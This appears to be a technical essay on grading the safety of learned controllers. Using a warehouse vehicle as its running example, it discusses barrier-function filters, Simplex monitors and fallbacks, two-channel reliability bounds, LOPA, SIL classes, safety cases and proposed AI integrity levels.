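Supervisors often use a control barrier function, which restricts commands more tightly as danger approaches. Designers choose a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, use a filter that selects the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies

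h(next state) − h(present state) ≥ −γ × h(present state)

γ is the largest share of the remaining margin, h, that the system may use up in one step. For the warehouse vehicle, h could be the distance to a standing worker minus the stopping distance. At 2 m/s and ten checks a second, the vehicle uses up 0.2 m of this margin per step. If γ is 0.08, the filter starts to slow the vehicle when the margin falls below 2.5 m, with the vehicle 4.1 m from the worker. If γ is 0.55, slowing starts when the margin falls below 0.36 m, about 2 m from the worker.

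Borquez and Fisac call such a set of filters "graded" because the filters can be ranked by caution. These grades are unrelated to those in IEC 61508. A more cautious filter leaves more room between the vehicle and the worker, but a single broken scanner would defeat it as easily as a less cautious one.

TR 5469 notes that the safe sets from barrier functions are typically conservative, and that barrier functions do not actively steer a system back towards safer states. It therefore suggests combining supervision with a backup by using barrier functions to decide when to switch to a conventional stabilising controller.

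### The claim that any wrong command is tolerable

Supporters of Simplex can claim that the system tolerates every wrong command from the learned controller, which is a stronger claim than any hardware fault tolerance (HFT) can support. The cause can be anything, including a gap in the training data, a software bug or a deliberate attack, because the safety proof does not depend on how the controller works. The system should survive any number of faults in the learned controller, so only faults in the monitor and fallback need to be counted, and one of those may be enough to lose the protection.

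Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, state the premises behind this claim:

- **Sound checking.** Every command that the monitor accepts really does satisfy the safety constraints. The monitor may also reject some safe commands.
- **A maintainable safe set.** The system starts in a set of states where the fallback always has a safe command available, and that command keeps the system in the set.
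- **A validity domain.** The safety software operates under the conditions for which its designers established the other two premises.

Their design also lets the learned controller revise a rejected command. The monitor returns the constraint that the command violated, such as the position of an obstacle, and the controller proposes another command. If that command also fails the check, the fallback acts. Their first theorem states that the command the system carries out always satisfies the safety constraints. This holds because the system can carry out only the original command, the revised command or the fallback's command. The first two must pass a sound check, and the fallback's command is safe by the premise about the safe set.

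The theorem covers one step at a time. To protect a whole journey, the constraints must also require that each accepted command leaves the system in the safe set. Otherwise the monitor could accept a command that causes no immediate harm but leaves the fallback with no safe response. Borquez and Fisac include this requirement in their definition of a valid monitor.

### When the safety layer may use learned outputs

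A simple monitor tends to stop the car too often. For example, a lidar can detect an object beside the road but can't determine whether it is in the car's lane. A learned lane detector could supply this information, but safety engineers normally keep learned outputs out of the safety layer, because an error there could disable the part meant to catch errors. Bansal and colleagues work out when an exception is acceptable. They draw the car's functions as a graph whose arrows show how a fault can spread, and compare each learned function with the one the safety layer guards, in their case obstacle detection.

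| Position of the learned function | Example | May the safety layer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| No path of arrows connects it with obstacle detection | Lane detection | Yes |
| Obstacle detection depends on it | Image preprocessing | No, because one fault could mislead both the obstacle detector and the safety layer |
| It depends on obstacle detection | Route planning | Not under this analysis, because the link would create a loop |

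Bansal and colleagues prove that if the lane detector works, a fault in the learned obstacle detector still cannot cause a failure. If both detectors are faulty, a safety layer that uses the lane detector makes failure more likely than one that ignores lanes. If each fault has a 50% chance of spreading along each arrow, the chance of a failure is 75% with no safety layer, 50% with a safety layer that ignores lanes, and 62.5% with one that uses them. They consider this case outside either safety layer's guarantee, since a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway.

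That argument is fair for roads but weaker for the warehouse. If the monitor used the policy's estimate of the aisle's edges to ignore people in the next aisle, a wrong estimate could make it ignore a worker directly ahead, even though the scanner alone would have triggered a stop.

"Independent" is also used narrowly here, to mean that no arrow runs between lane detection and obstacle detection. The two can still use the same sensors, and in the system that Bansal and colleagues tested, one end-to-end driving model produces both outputs. Glare on the camera could therefore cause both to fail in the same scene, just as hard demands can cause separately written programs to fail together.

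Bansal and colleagues ran the tests in the CARLA driving simulator. They made the learned driver miss an obstacle by replaying the commands it had given on an empty road. They compared the driver alone with the driver plus Perception Simplex, an earlier safety layer that ignores lanes, and with the driver plus the new layer. Each setup ran ten times in each of two scenes.

| System | Collisions with an obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed with an obstacle beside the lane |
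|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, using lanes | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The lane information prevented many needless stops. The tests are much weaker evidence of safety, since ten runs without a collision show with 95% confidence only that the collision rate is at most 26%. The case for safety depends on the proof, and the tests did not check its premises. The roads had no traffic, the weather was clear, the obstacles stood still, and the researchers assumed the sensors and the lane detector worked.

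The driving model could not accept constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested the second chance in another simulator, nuPlan. There, the car completed 29 of 39 routes after the safety layer reported a missed obstacle to the planner. Success depended on the planner starting a lane change before the car entered the braking zone.

### Two physical machines with a fallback

Nesti and colleagues built Simplex systems for a pendulum and a small rover. Each system runs on a single chip, and a hypervisor (software that runs beneath the operating systems) divides the chip into two isolated parts. The neural network runs under Linux in one part, while the monitor and fallback run in the other, which is the only part that controls the motors. Three of the seven researchers have financial ties to the hypervisor's maker.

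The pendulum is a pole that the controller must keep upright at the end of a rotating arm. Its state x consists of two angles and two angular speeds. From these, the monitor calculates an instability index, xᵀPx, where the matrix P defines an ellipsoid of states from which the fallback can restore balance. The index is 0 when the pole is in equilibrium and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The fallback takes over at 1, and the network regains control only when the index is below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between the two. When a strong push led the network towards instability, the fallback took over and rebalanced the pole.

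The rover drives along a corridor at up to about 3 m/s. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the monitor limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then 1 m/s, and finally stops it until a person lets it continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms lidar cycle. They also simulated a cyberattack by doubling the network's speed commands, to a maximum of 2 m/s. The monitor reduced the speed several times, and the rover reached the end of the corridor.

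These tests show that a learned controller and a fallback can share a small computer and exchange control quickly enough for a fast machine, but not that the rover tolerates every command. Nesti and colleagues kept the distance thresholds at the rover's sides short because longer ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor about 2 m wide. They considered this acceptable partly because the network cannot normally command more than 1 m/s. The protection at the sides therefore depends on a property of the controller, a dependence that a Simplex design is supposed to avoid.

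### How the premises can fail

A monitor's check can be sound only for objects that its sensor detects. Bansal and colleagues use a lidar method that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 m. The method is then certain to detect an object 0.5 m high from 20 m away, but a person lying on the road, 0.3 m high, only from 10 m. A car that reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within 20 m from about 46 km/h, but within 10 m only from about 31 km/h. These numbers are illustrative, but any such guarantee comes with a speed limit that depends on the smallest object the designers want to protect.

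The guarantee also assumes that obstacles stand still or move away. Warehouse workers routinely walk towards the vehicle, which puts the situation outside the validity domain.

Errors in the model of the machine are just as serious. Borquez and Fisac simulated a racing car with a filter designed for a friction coefficient of 1.05, then reduced the friction to 0.6 without changing the filter. They ran 60 laps in each condition.

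| Filter | Crashes at the expected friction | Crashes at the lower friction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 60 |
| Permissive (γ = 0.55) | 0 | 10 |
| Cautious (γ = 0.08) | 0 | 0 |
| Adjusted to the policy's confidence | 0 | 0 |

Both fixed filters kept the car safe as long as their model was right. When it was wrong, the permissive filter allowed some crashes, while the cautious one happened to have enough margin to prevent them. The same would happen with the warehouse vehicle on a wet floor, where it needs 2.6 m to stop from 2 m/s. A filter that starts slowing it 4.1 m from the worker leaves enough room, but one that starts at 2 m does not.

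The adjusted filter became more cautious when an image-like reconstruction of the policy's lidar scans was poor, a sign of unfamiliar surroundings. It was also slightly faster than the cautious filter. It could not measure friction, but it worked because the unfamiliar places were sharp corners, where low friction was also most dangerous. A puddle in a familiar warehouse aisle might not reduce the policy's confidence.

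Engineers also prove safety for simplified models, such as one in which a vehicle reaches its commanded speed instantly. *Safety of Layered Control Systems via Control Barrier Morphisms* (Ames, Moeller and colleagues, 2026) generalises a condition under which such a proof applies to the full machine. The difference between the commanded and actual motion must shrink faster than the filter allows the safety margin to shrink, and the machine must start with enough margin to cover the initial difference. A heavy pallet that slows the vehicle's response could break this condition even if the filter stays the same.

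Nesti and colleagues checked their pendulum model by varying its parameters by 5% and sampling the edge of the ellipsoid. They found no state from which the fallback would have failed, but noted that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. The wet floor halves the warehouse vehicle's deceleration, a far larger change than the 5% they tested.

Timing can also invalidate a proof. The pendulum's controller has to act every 4 ms. In 10,000 measurements, sending the state to the network and getting a command back took up to 3.98 ms. The system could tolerate a slower response, because the monitor checks whether the command is fresh and can switch to the fallback. But to save time and computing resources, Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction of the next state. They acknowledge that one bad command could therefore push the pole beyond recovery before the next check. This never happened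 in their experiments, probably because the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true set of recoverable states.

The learned controller and the fallback may share hardware as well. The hypervisor can stop a crash in Linux from spreading to the monitor, but both depend on the same chip. On the rover, the network and the monitor also use distances from the same lidar. If the lidar overestimated every distance, the network could drive the rover towards a wall without triggering the monitor. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults but did not build one.

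On the warehouse vehicle, the policy and the fallback share the brakes. A policy that speeds up and brakes hard at every corner will wear them down, even if the monitor is right to accept each command. Acceptable commands can therefore cause damage as they accumulate, even in a system that may tolerate any single wrong command.

Finally, a good policy rarely triggers the fallback. If a better policy reduced demands to one a day, the 2,995 demands that took 21 days in the earlier testing example would take more than eight years, or a month across a fleet of 100. A seized brake could also go unnoticed for longer. Staff can compensate with scheduled test stops, but these should include heavy loads and wet floors, because a daily test with an empty vehicle on a dry floor would find the seized brake but miss the wrong threshold.

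### A complex channel and a possibly perfect one

Since any of these premises may be false, a developer needs a way to account for the doubt. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, provide one for systems with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is complex and presumably has faults, so its developers can claim only that it rarely fails. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it is "possibly perfect" and may never fail on any demand. The result is

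P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on that demand) × P(B is imperfect)

On the warehouse vehicle, A is the policy, which normally stops for people by itself, and B is the monitor with its fallback. If the policy fails on at most one encounter in 1,000, and the chance that B is imperfect is 1%, the vehicle fails with a probability of at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per encounter. The bound follows in three steps:

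1. The vehicle fails only if A and B both fail on the same encounter.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the probability that both fail is no greater than the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Whether B is perfect does not vary from one encounter to the next. A failure of A on a particular encounter therefore does not change the chance that B is imperfect, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

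The failure probabilities of two ordinary channels cannot simply be multiplied, because the failures are correlated. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by never using the probability that B fails on a demand. Their bound in effect assumes the worst possible correlation, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does. An imperfect monitor would usually do better, so the true failure probability may be much lower than the bound.

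The assessor's uncertainty can reintroduce some dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, describe the product as an "aleatory" result, meaning that it applies to the true values of the two probabilities. An assessor has only estimates, and the same circumstances may make both too optimistic. Suppose the developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful developer would give the policy a failure probability of 0.2 × 10⁻³ and the monitor a 0.2% chance of imperfection, and a careless one would give them 1.8 × 10⁻³ and 1.8%. The averages are still 10⁻³ and 1%, but the average of the products is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, about 64% above the 10⁻⁵ obtained by multiplying the averages.

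The bound is also per encounter, which can make it look better than it is. With six encounters an hour, 10⁻⁵ per encounter is 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. A warehouse owner would also never observe this rate, because it averages two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that the monitor and fallback never fail, and a 1% chance that every vehicle in the fleet has the same flaw, which would leave only the policy's own limit of one failure in 1,000 encounters.

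### What "perfect" has to include

A program can match its specification and still be imperfect for the purposes of the bound. Once the monitor's 1.6 m threshold is known to be too short on a wet floor, the probability of imperfection is 1, and the bound is no better than the policy's 10⁻³. For the vehicle, "perfect" must therefore cover the code, the threshold, the assumed braking performance, the scanner's ability to detect people, the timing of the checks and the behaviour of the fallback.

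The developer can narrow the claim to a stated operating domain, such as dry floors and people who walk no faster than 1 m/s. This makes perfection more plausible but leaves out encounters outside those limits. The developer would have to estimate how often those encounters occur and add the failures they could cause.

Perfection does not cover wear either, which can disable a scanner even if its design is flawless. As in the calculation for two scanners, a scanner tested once a year has an average 0.2% chance of already being blind. If wear is independent of which scenes are hard for the policy, this adds about 10⁻³ × 0.002 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter to the bound. Failures of the brakes and the switch would add more.

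The 1% figure is the hardest part to justify. Supporting it with 95% confidence from past successes alone would take 299 comparable monitors, all free of flaws, and hardly any developer has such a record. The main evidence has to come from the design: a program short enough to check completely, a proof that the fallback can stop the vehicle, and brake tests that confirm the numbers in the proof. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues apply the product only to cases where the second channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect, and a neural network that monitors another neural network would hardly qualify.

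Operating experience can strengthen the claim. Suppose an assessor gives the monitor and fallback a 10% chance of being imperfect, and believes that any flaw would cause a failure on one demand in 1,000. After 2,995 demands without a failure, the chance of imperfection falls to about 0.6%. If the flaw would cause a failure only once in a million demands, the chance hardly changes. If the flaw causes failures only on wet floors and all the demands occurred on dry floors, the chance does not change at all.

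After each retraining, the developer must show again that the policy fails on at most one encounter in 1,000. The 1% figure for the monitor and fallback remains valid as long as they were designed to handle any command and the new policy keeps the vehicle within the conditions they were designed for.

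## Grading a whole arrangement of layers

Hardware fault tolerance, systematic capability and coverage each describe part of the vehicle's protection, but the risk to a worker in the aisle depends on the whole vehicle. Engineers disagree about how to grade all the layers together. Some would grade only the conventional layers and treat the learned controller as untrusted. Others would deny a class to any learned component, replace classes with a safety case, or create new integrity levels for AI.

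### An untrusted controller inside graded layers

Functional safety standards have long allowed for controllers that nobody trusts. Clause 7.5.2.4 of IEC 61508-1 lets designers leave a machine's ordinary control system outside the graded safety systems, even though its failures place demands on them. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System* draws on an explanation that IEC published in 2005, when the first edition was current, and lists four conditions:

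- The designers assume that the control system fails dangerously more than 10⁻⁵ times per hour.
- They demonstrate that it fails no more often than they have assumed.
- They determine every dangerous failure mode that they can reasonably foresee.
- They keep the control system separate from all the safety systems and independent of them.

The upper limit of the SIL 1 band is 10⁻⁵ per hour. A designer who claimed a lower rate would be claiming the performance of a safety system without meeting the requirements for one. Even if retraining reduced a policy's hazardous actions to one in a million hours, its developer could not enter a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour in the safety calculation.

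The warehouse policy easily satisfies the first condition. In the first warehouse it failed on one encounter in 5,000, which at six encounters an hour is one hazardous action in about 830 hours. This rounds to one in 1,000 hours, or 10⁻³ per hour, which is 100 times the limit. The rate is also quick to demonstrate. A fleet of 100 vehicles running continuously would produce about 73 hazardous actions in a month, enough to estimate the rate to within about a quarter, provided that someone can recognise them.

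*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) points out that hazard analysts treat any control system as a black box, so they can decide whether a neural network controller needs a SIL by the same methods they use for other controllers. An AI system may need one if it performs safety-relevant tasks, but not if other equipment performs all of those tasks.

The conditions on failure modes and independence are harder to meet. Engineers can list the ways a conventional speed controller fails, such as sticking at full speed or ignoring a command to slow down, but a policy can fail through any sequence of steering and speed commands, in response to scenes that nobody has imagined. Designers can avoid having to list these failures by assuming that every command is possible, as in a Simplex system, but then the monitor and fallback must cope with all of them.

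The vehicle only partly meets the independence requirement. The scanner has its own sensor and program, but the policy and the fallback share the brakes. The exemption also ends if the safety argument relies on the policy for anything, such as avoiding loads above the scanning plane.

### Multiplying the credit for several layers

One way to grade a whole arrangement is to multiply the effects of its layers. Process plants do this with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the probability that each layer fails to stop the accident. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a closed valve would overpressurise a tank once a year. An automatic shutdown that fails on one demand in 100 and a relief valve that fails on one in 10 reduce this to once in 1,000 years. In a fuller version of the example, adding another shutdown function with a failure probability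 of 0.05 reduces the estimated frequency from once in 833 years to once in 16,667 years.

An ordinary control system can also count as a layer, but only for a risk reduction factor of 10. Lundteigen explains that nobody can claim it is more reliable than the minimum required of a SIL 1 function. It gets no credit if its own malfunction started the event. A layer that cannot act in the scenario gets a failure probability of 1, so it leaves the result unchanged.

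In a podcast, the process safety consultancy Kenexis explains the corresponding conditions in IEC 61511. Clause 9.3 sets the ceiling of 10, allows at most two such credits in one scenario, and requires independence. Clause 9.4 requires an assessment of common causes. Ed Marszal, the speaker, warns that a control system with a second controller on hot standby does not count as redundant. By the same reasoning, a spare computer running the same policy would not give the vehicle extra credit.

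Under these conditions, a LOPA of the warehouse might credit the policy with stopping nine times in 10 when a worker steps out from between two racks, because the policy did not initiate the event. The policy gets no credit when it steers towards a worker in plain view. The interlock gets no credit in either case if the vehicle is moving at 1.5 m/s.

The vehicle's builder could not rely on such a calculation anyway. IEC's guide to safety-related control systems on machines, *Safety of machinery* (2023), does not count LOPA or the ordinary control system as a measure for reducing risk. This restriction is sensible for the vehicle because the layers' failure probabilities can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently in the given scenario, and a pallet in glossy film could mislead the cameras and the scanner together.

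### A mapping of monitors to existing clauses

The 2020 paper by Morikawa and Matsubara connects this approach with particular clauses. They describe five ways to bring statistical machine learning closer to functional safety standards, and score each from 0 to 3 (lower is better) for development work, hardware cost, difficulty and work after retraining. The scores are their rough judgements, not measurements.

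| Concept | Where it fits in the standards | Total score | Score for work after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety monitor | IEC 61508-2, clause 7.4; ISO 13849-1, Category 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Redundant learned components | ISO 26262-5, on faults that occur independently | 11 | 2 |
| Assessed training process | IEC 61508-3, on existing software | 7 | 2 |
| Measured dangerous failure rate | IEC TS 62998-1, on safety-related sensors | 5 | 2 |
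| Proven in use | IEC 61508-3, ISO 26262-8 and ISO 13849-1 | 5 | 3 |

For the monitor, Morikawa and Matsubara rely on clause 7.4.2.3 of IEC 61508-2, which requires the monitor and the learned component to be sufficiently independent. Designers must analyse failures that could affect both, or spread from one to the other, and remove the underlying causes. They can then treat the learned component as not safety-related, and develop the monitor to the SIL that the component would otherwise have needed. Morikawa and Matsubara consider this the most applicable of the five concepts in practice, despite the cost of the additional hardware.

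Category 2 matches the structure well because it has a working channel and separate test equipment that can bring about a safe state. However, if the policy were the working channel and its hazardous actions counted as dangerous failures, its mean time to dangerous failure would be 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. That falls far short of the lowest band in ISO 13849-1, which starts at three years. Developers can therefore follow the Category 2 layout, but they cannot use the mapping to assign the vehicle a performance level.

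The score of 1 for work after retraining is also too optimistic. It assumes that a developer who retrains the component only has to repeat the integration tests. In the CARLA driving experiment, coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.57 between two versions of the driver, even though the monitor had not changed and would presumably have passed an integration test with both.

### Refusing a class to anything learned

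Some engineers would avoid these difficulties by keeping learned components out of safety functions. Lundteigen states that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) says the standard advises against AI at SIL 2 and above, and that IEC 60880 for nuclear plants and DO-178C for aircraft exclude it at high levels. Both readings of IEC 61508 are broader than the wording of the entry in its Part 3, which concerns AI for fault correction and lets developers justify an exception.

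The reasons for the refusal are more persuasive than its wording. Part 3 lists properties that safety software should have, and Lundteigen considers four of them hard to achieve with AI: a match with the specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour.

Safety requirements for railways can be very strict. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of the Copenhagen Metro, where interlocking and the control of speed profiles are SIL 4 functions and door management is SIL 3. A SIL 4 function at the strict end of its band would fail about once in 100,000 years. According to the paper, railways do not currently use AI to detect obstacles on the track, because lives depend on detecting them correctly.

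A refusal is easy to understand and enforce. It also encourages designers to put safety functions in simple equipment, where grades have a clear meaning. A supplier can't use an impressive test result to get around the rule. Even the least demanding SIL 4 claim would take about 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours to support with 95% confidence.

But the rule applies only to safety functions, so the warehouse vehicle could comply and still have a learned policy. Workers near it would be no safer, because the rule doesn't change how often the policy acts hazardously or how many of those actions the scanner catches. The rule can also leave a hazard without any protective layer. No conventional sensor on the vehicle detects loads that jut out above the scanning plane, whereas a learned camera monitor might detect most of them.

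A less rigid version would allow the builder to add the camera monitor and let it command stops, but require the vehicle's risk to be calculated as if the monitor were absent. Workers would benefit from the monitor as long as its needless stops caused no new accidents, and nobody would have to prove how reliable it was. The drawback is that the builder would pay for a monitor that doesn't lower the vehicle's calculated risk.

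The word "learned" also covers very different things, including a straight line fitted to 200 brake tests. It would make little sense to refuse that line a fault-tolerance class when a handbook formula with the same two parameters could have one.

### A safety case in place of a class

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use and environment. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the ExamAI project, proposes such arguments because the SIL concept is generally not sufficient for AI. One reason is that the tables in IEC 61508 match development methods for programmed software to each SIL but have nothing comparable for training. Another is that AI can hardly achieve the required performance in practice. For example, a low-demand SIL 4 function is allowed to fail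 on fewer than one in 10,000 demands.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around a safety case. It lists many topics that the case must address but lets developers choose the design and methods. The IET's guidance similarly organises an AI assurance case into ten "pillars", including data, security, human factors and maintenance. Developers must consider the pillars together because a weakness in one can undermine another. In the warehouse, for instance, a maintenance rule about worn brakes affects the distance the monitor needs.

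The vehicle's safety case might begin with the claim that the vehicle will injure people no more than a stated number of times per million hours, in one building and with one version of the policy. Supporting claims would cover how often the policy acts hazardously, how many of those actions the scanner catches, how often the hardware fails and how well the floor grips. A fault-tolerance class doesn't cover floor grip, but a safety case can include it and name the person who checks for leaks.

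The argument still needs measurements. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest adapting a formula for safety-related sensors, in which a learned component must give an acceptable output with probability

P > 1 − L/D

L is the maximum permitted number of dangerous failures per hour, and D is how many times per hour the function must respond. With six encounters an hour and the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the component may fail on at most one encounter in 6 million.

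In the paper's example, a learned component measures distance with normally distributed errors. SIL 3 requires the error to stay within tolerance with a probability above 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, so the tolerance must be about 5.6 times the standard deviation. If the vehicle could tolerate an error of 0.1 m, the standard deviation could be at most 18 mm.

A developer could measure that in an afternoon, but a few thousand ordinary readings give little evidence about an error that should occur less than once in 40 million. A network that mistakes a grey overall for the floor behind it may be wrong by two metres, even if its usual errors vary little. The formula gives a useful target, but evidence that a network meets it has to include these rare scenes.

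Safety cases have other weaknesses. The company that writes the argument usually also sells the product, and a warehouse owner cannot easily compare two long arguments from competing makers. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the 2019 draft of UL 4600 specifies what to argue but not how, and that complying with it does not guarantee safety. The IET acknowledges that engineers do not yet agree on the AI life cycle, and that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

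These are reasons to require some common measurements in every safety case, but not to prefer a class that omits them. If two makers both had to report coverage for people on wet and dry floors, the owner could compare their figures.

### New integrity levels for AI

New levels for AI would keep the convenience of a grade. Diemert, Millet and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, propose a scheme that works in several steps:

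1. Engineers divide a function into conventional components and AI components.
2. They assign a SIL to the function in the usual way.
3. They assess the complexity of each AI component's input and how far its output is non-deterministic.
4. They combine these assessments with the SIL to find an AI-SIL, which sets the level of rigour for developing the component.

The scheme distinguishes components that a ban on learning would treat alike. A model that estimates stopping distance from load takes one number as input, while the driving policy takes endlessly varied camera images. At the same SIL, the policy would need more rigorous work.

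The ExamAI paper *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* describes a similar option. Standards could define development steps for a particular kind of AI, with new tables that recommend methods for each SIL, so that developers would know what to do and assessors would know what to check. ISO/IEC TR 5469 already moves in this direction with its usage levels and technology classes. While the report was being prepared, KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* described this part as an attempt at a qualitative overview of risk levels.

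Any new table has to meet a demanding condition, which ExamAI itself states. At a given SIL, the methods for AI should be as effective as the traditional methods are for programmed software. Engineers have decades of experience with code reviews and structural testing, yet they still have no formula that connects these methods to failure rates. They have much less experience with methods for collecting images or choosing a network. A high level of rigour would therefore show how hard a developer had worked, but not yet how much safer the policy had become.

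A level can also be based on the wrong tests. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) argues that developers need to test performance on inputs unlike the training data before assigning such levels. A policy that meets its target on familiar aisles may still do badly in a warehouse with different lighting.

There are also enough scales already. The same paper lines up several industries' levels by approximate failure rate. At about 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, it places SIL 3 in IEC 61508, ASIL B and C in cars, and level B in aircraft. An AI-SIL would add another label for buyers to interpret. A SIL also applies to a function, not a single component, so the owner could not infer from an excellent AI-SIL for the policy how the vehicle performs with its monitor.

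### The vehicle's accident rate

Whichever position one favours, the vehicle has some rate of accidents. With the illustrative figures, a developer can estimate it in three steps:

1. The policy acts hazardously 10⁻³ times per hour.
2. The monitor and fallback stop 99.9% of these actions in time, a coverage of 0.999. The uncovered rate is 10⁻³ × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶ per hour.
3. The scanner also fails undetected 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. Adding this gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour.

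The last step assumes that every undetected failure leads to an accident, which is only slightly pessimistic. A blind scanner stays blind until the yearly test or the policy's next hazardous action. The policy takes a hazardous action every 1,000 hours on average, so one comes before the test about nine times in 10. The estimate leaves out failures of the switch, the fallback and the brakes, and including them would make the result worse.

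A second scanner reduces the hardware part to 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the total falls to about 1.03 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose retraining halves the policy's hazardous actions, to 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, but the remaining ones are harder to catch, so coverage falls to 0.997. The uncovered rate rises to 5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.003 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

| Policy and scanners | Scanner hardware qualifies for | Uncovered actions per hour | Accidents per hour | Accidents per year in a fleet of 100 |
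|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, one scanner | SIL 2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 |
| Original policy, two scanners | SIL 3 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.03 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 |
| Retrained policy, one scanner | SIL 2 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 |
| Retrained policy, two scanners | SIL 3 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.53 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 |

All four accident rates lie in the SIL 1 band. The comparison is loose, because SIL bands apply to safety functions and not to whole vehicles, but it shows that the hardware grade can be a poor guide to the accident rate. Adding the second scanner raises the hardware grade from SIL 2 to SIL 3, which suggests a tenfold improvement, but the accident rate falls by less than a third. The scanner is still worth having because it prevents about 0.4 accidents a year in the fleet.

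The retrained policy with two scanners is about as dangerous as the original policy with one. The developer would need coverage of at least 0.998 to break even after halving the hazardous actions. Someone who looked only at the policy's test results and the scanners' certificate would think the vehicle had improved on both counts.

Improving coverage is the more effective remedy here, but the improvement is hard to demonstrate. For the accident rate to match the SIL 3 band of the two scanners, the monitor could miss only about seven hazardous actions in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 41,000 hazardous actions without a miss, which the fleet of 100 vehicles would need 47 years to produce. Demonstrating even the original coverage of 0.999 would take 3.4 years. A developer would have to rely on simulation, or on a proof that the monitor and fallback can handle any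 command.

Extra layers help only if they cover actions that the other layers miss. If the developer divided the uncovered rate by 10 to credit the interlock, the estimate would fall from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ per hour, even though the interlock would not prevent any collisions at or below 2 m/s.

All these figures are for dry floors. Suppose 1% of the original policy's hazardous actions occur on wet floors, where the monitor's 1.6 m threshold is too short, so the monitor always stops the vehicle too late. Overall coverage drops to 0.989, and the uncovered rate rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is more than the SIL 1 band allows and about 11 times the rate in a dry warehouse. The number of scanners has almost no effect on this rate.

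### Five headings for each layer

A hardware class leaves out several things that affect the accident rate, so a maker could describe each layer under five headings. The vehicle description below is an illustration and is not part of any standard.

| Heading | Monitor (scanner and program) | Fallback braking controller | Speed interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware tolerance | HFT 0 with one scanner, 1 with two | HFT 0 | HFT 0 |
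| Systematic capability | SC 2 for the program | Not yet assessed; a short conventional program | Not yet assessed; no software, but the wiring and speed limit need checking |
| Independence | Has its own sensor; glossy film can mislead both the scanner and the cameras | Shares the brakes with the policy and waits for the monitor's command | Has its own speed switch and cuts the motor's supply |
| Coverage for this policy version | 0.999 together with the fallback; 0.997 after retraining | None without the monitor | None for collisions at or below 2 m/s; not measured above that |
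| Validity of the hazard definition | A standing person on a dry floor, with no load above the scanning plane | Braking at 2 m/s², and standstill is safe | A limit chosen for the dry stopping distance |

In the table, the floor's grip appears under all three layers, so a leaking pipe affects the whole arrangement. The fallback contributes nothing without the monitor, so the owner should not count them as two separate chances to avoid a collision. Retraining changes the values in only one row, but the developer must also check the row below it, because a new policy may take the vehicle into situations that the designers did not consider.

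Reducing the table to a letter or a number would be convenient, because buyers want to compare products and a regulator or an insurer may need a clear minimum. Engineers already use SILs to summarise quite different requirements in one figure. Lundteigen explains that a SIL sets a failure rate and also determines how strict the requirements are for hardware architecture, software and working procedures. A function must meet all of these requirements to earn the SIL.

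A maker could extend this principle by giving each heading a level and grading the layer by the lowest level. A layer with good hardware but a bad threshold would then get a low grade. But the interlock would get the worst possible grade because it stops few of the policy's hazardous actions, even though the monitor and fallback rely on its speed limit. The standards also have no agreed levels for coverage or for the validity of a hazard definition, so someone would have to decide whether a coverage of 0.999 is as good as SC 2.

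Averaging the marks would be worse. A wet floor would lower the mark for the hazard definition, but a second scanner would raise the mark for hardware. The average could then stay the same while the accident rate rose tenfold.

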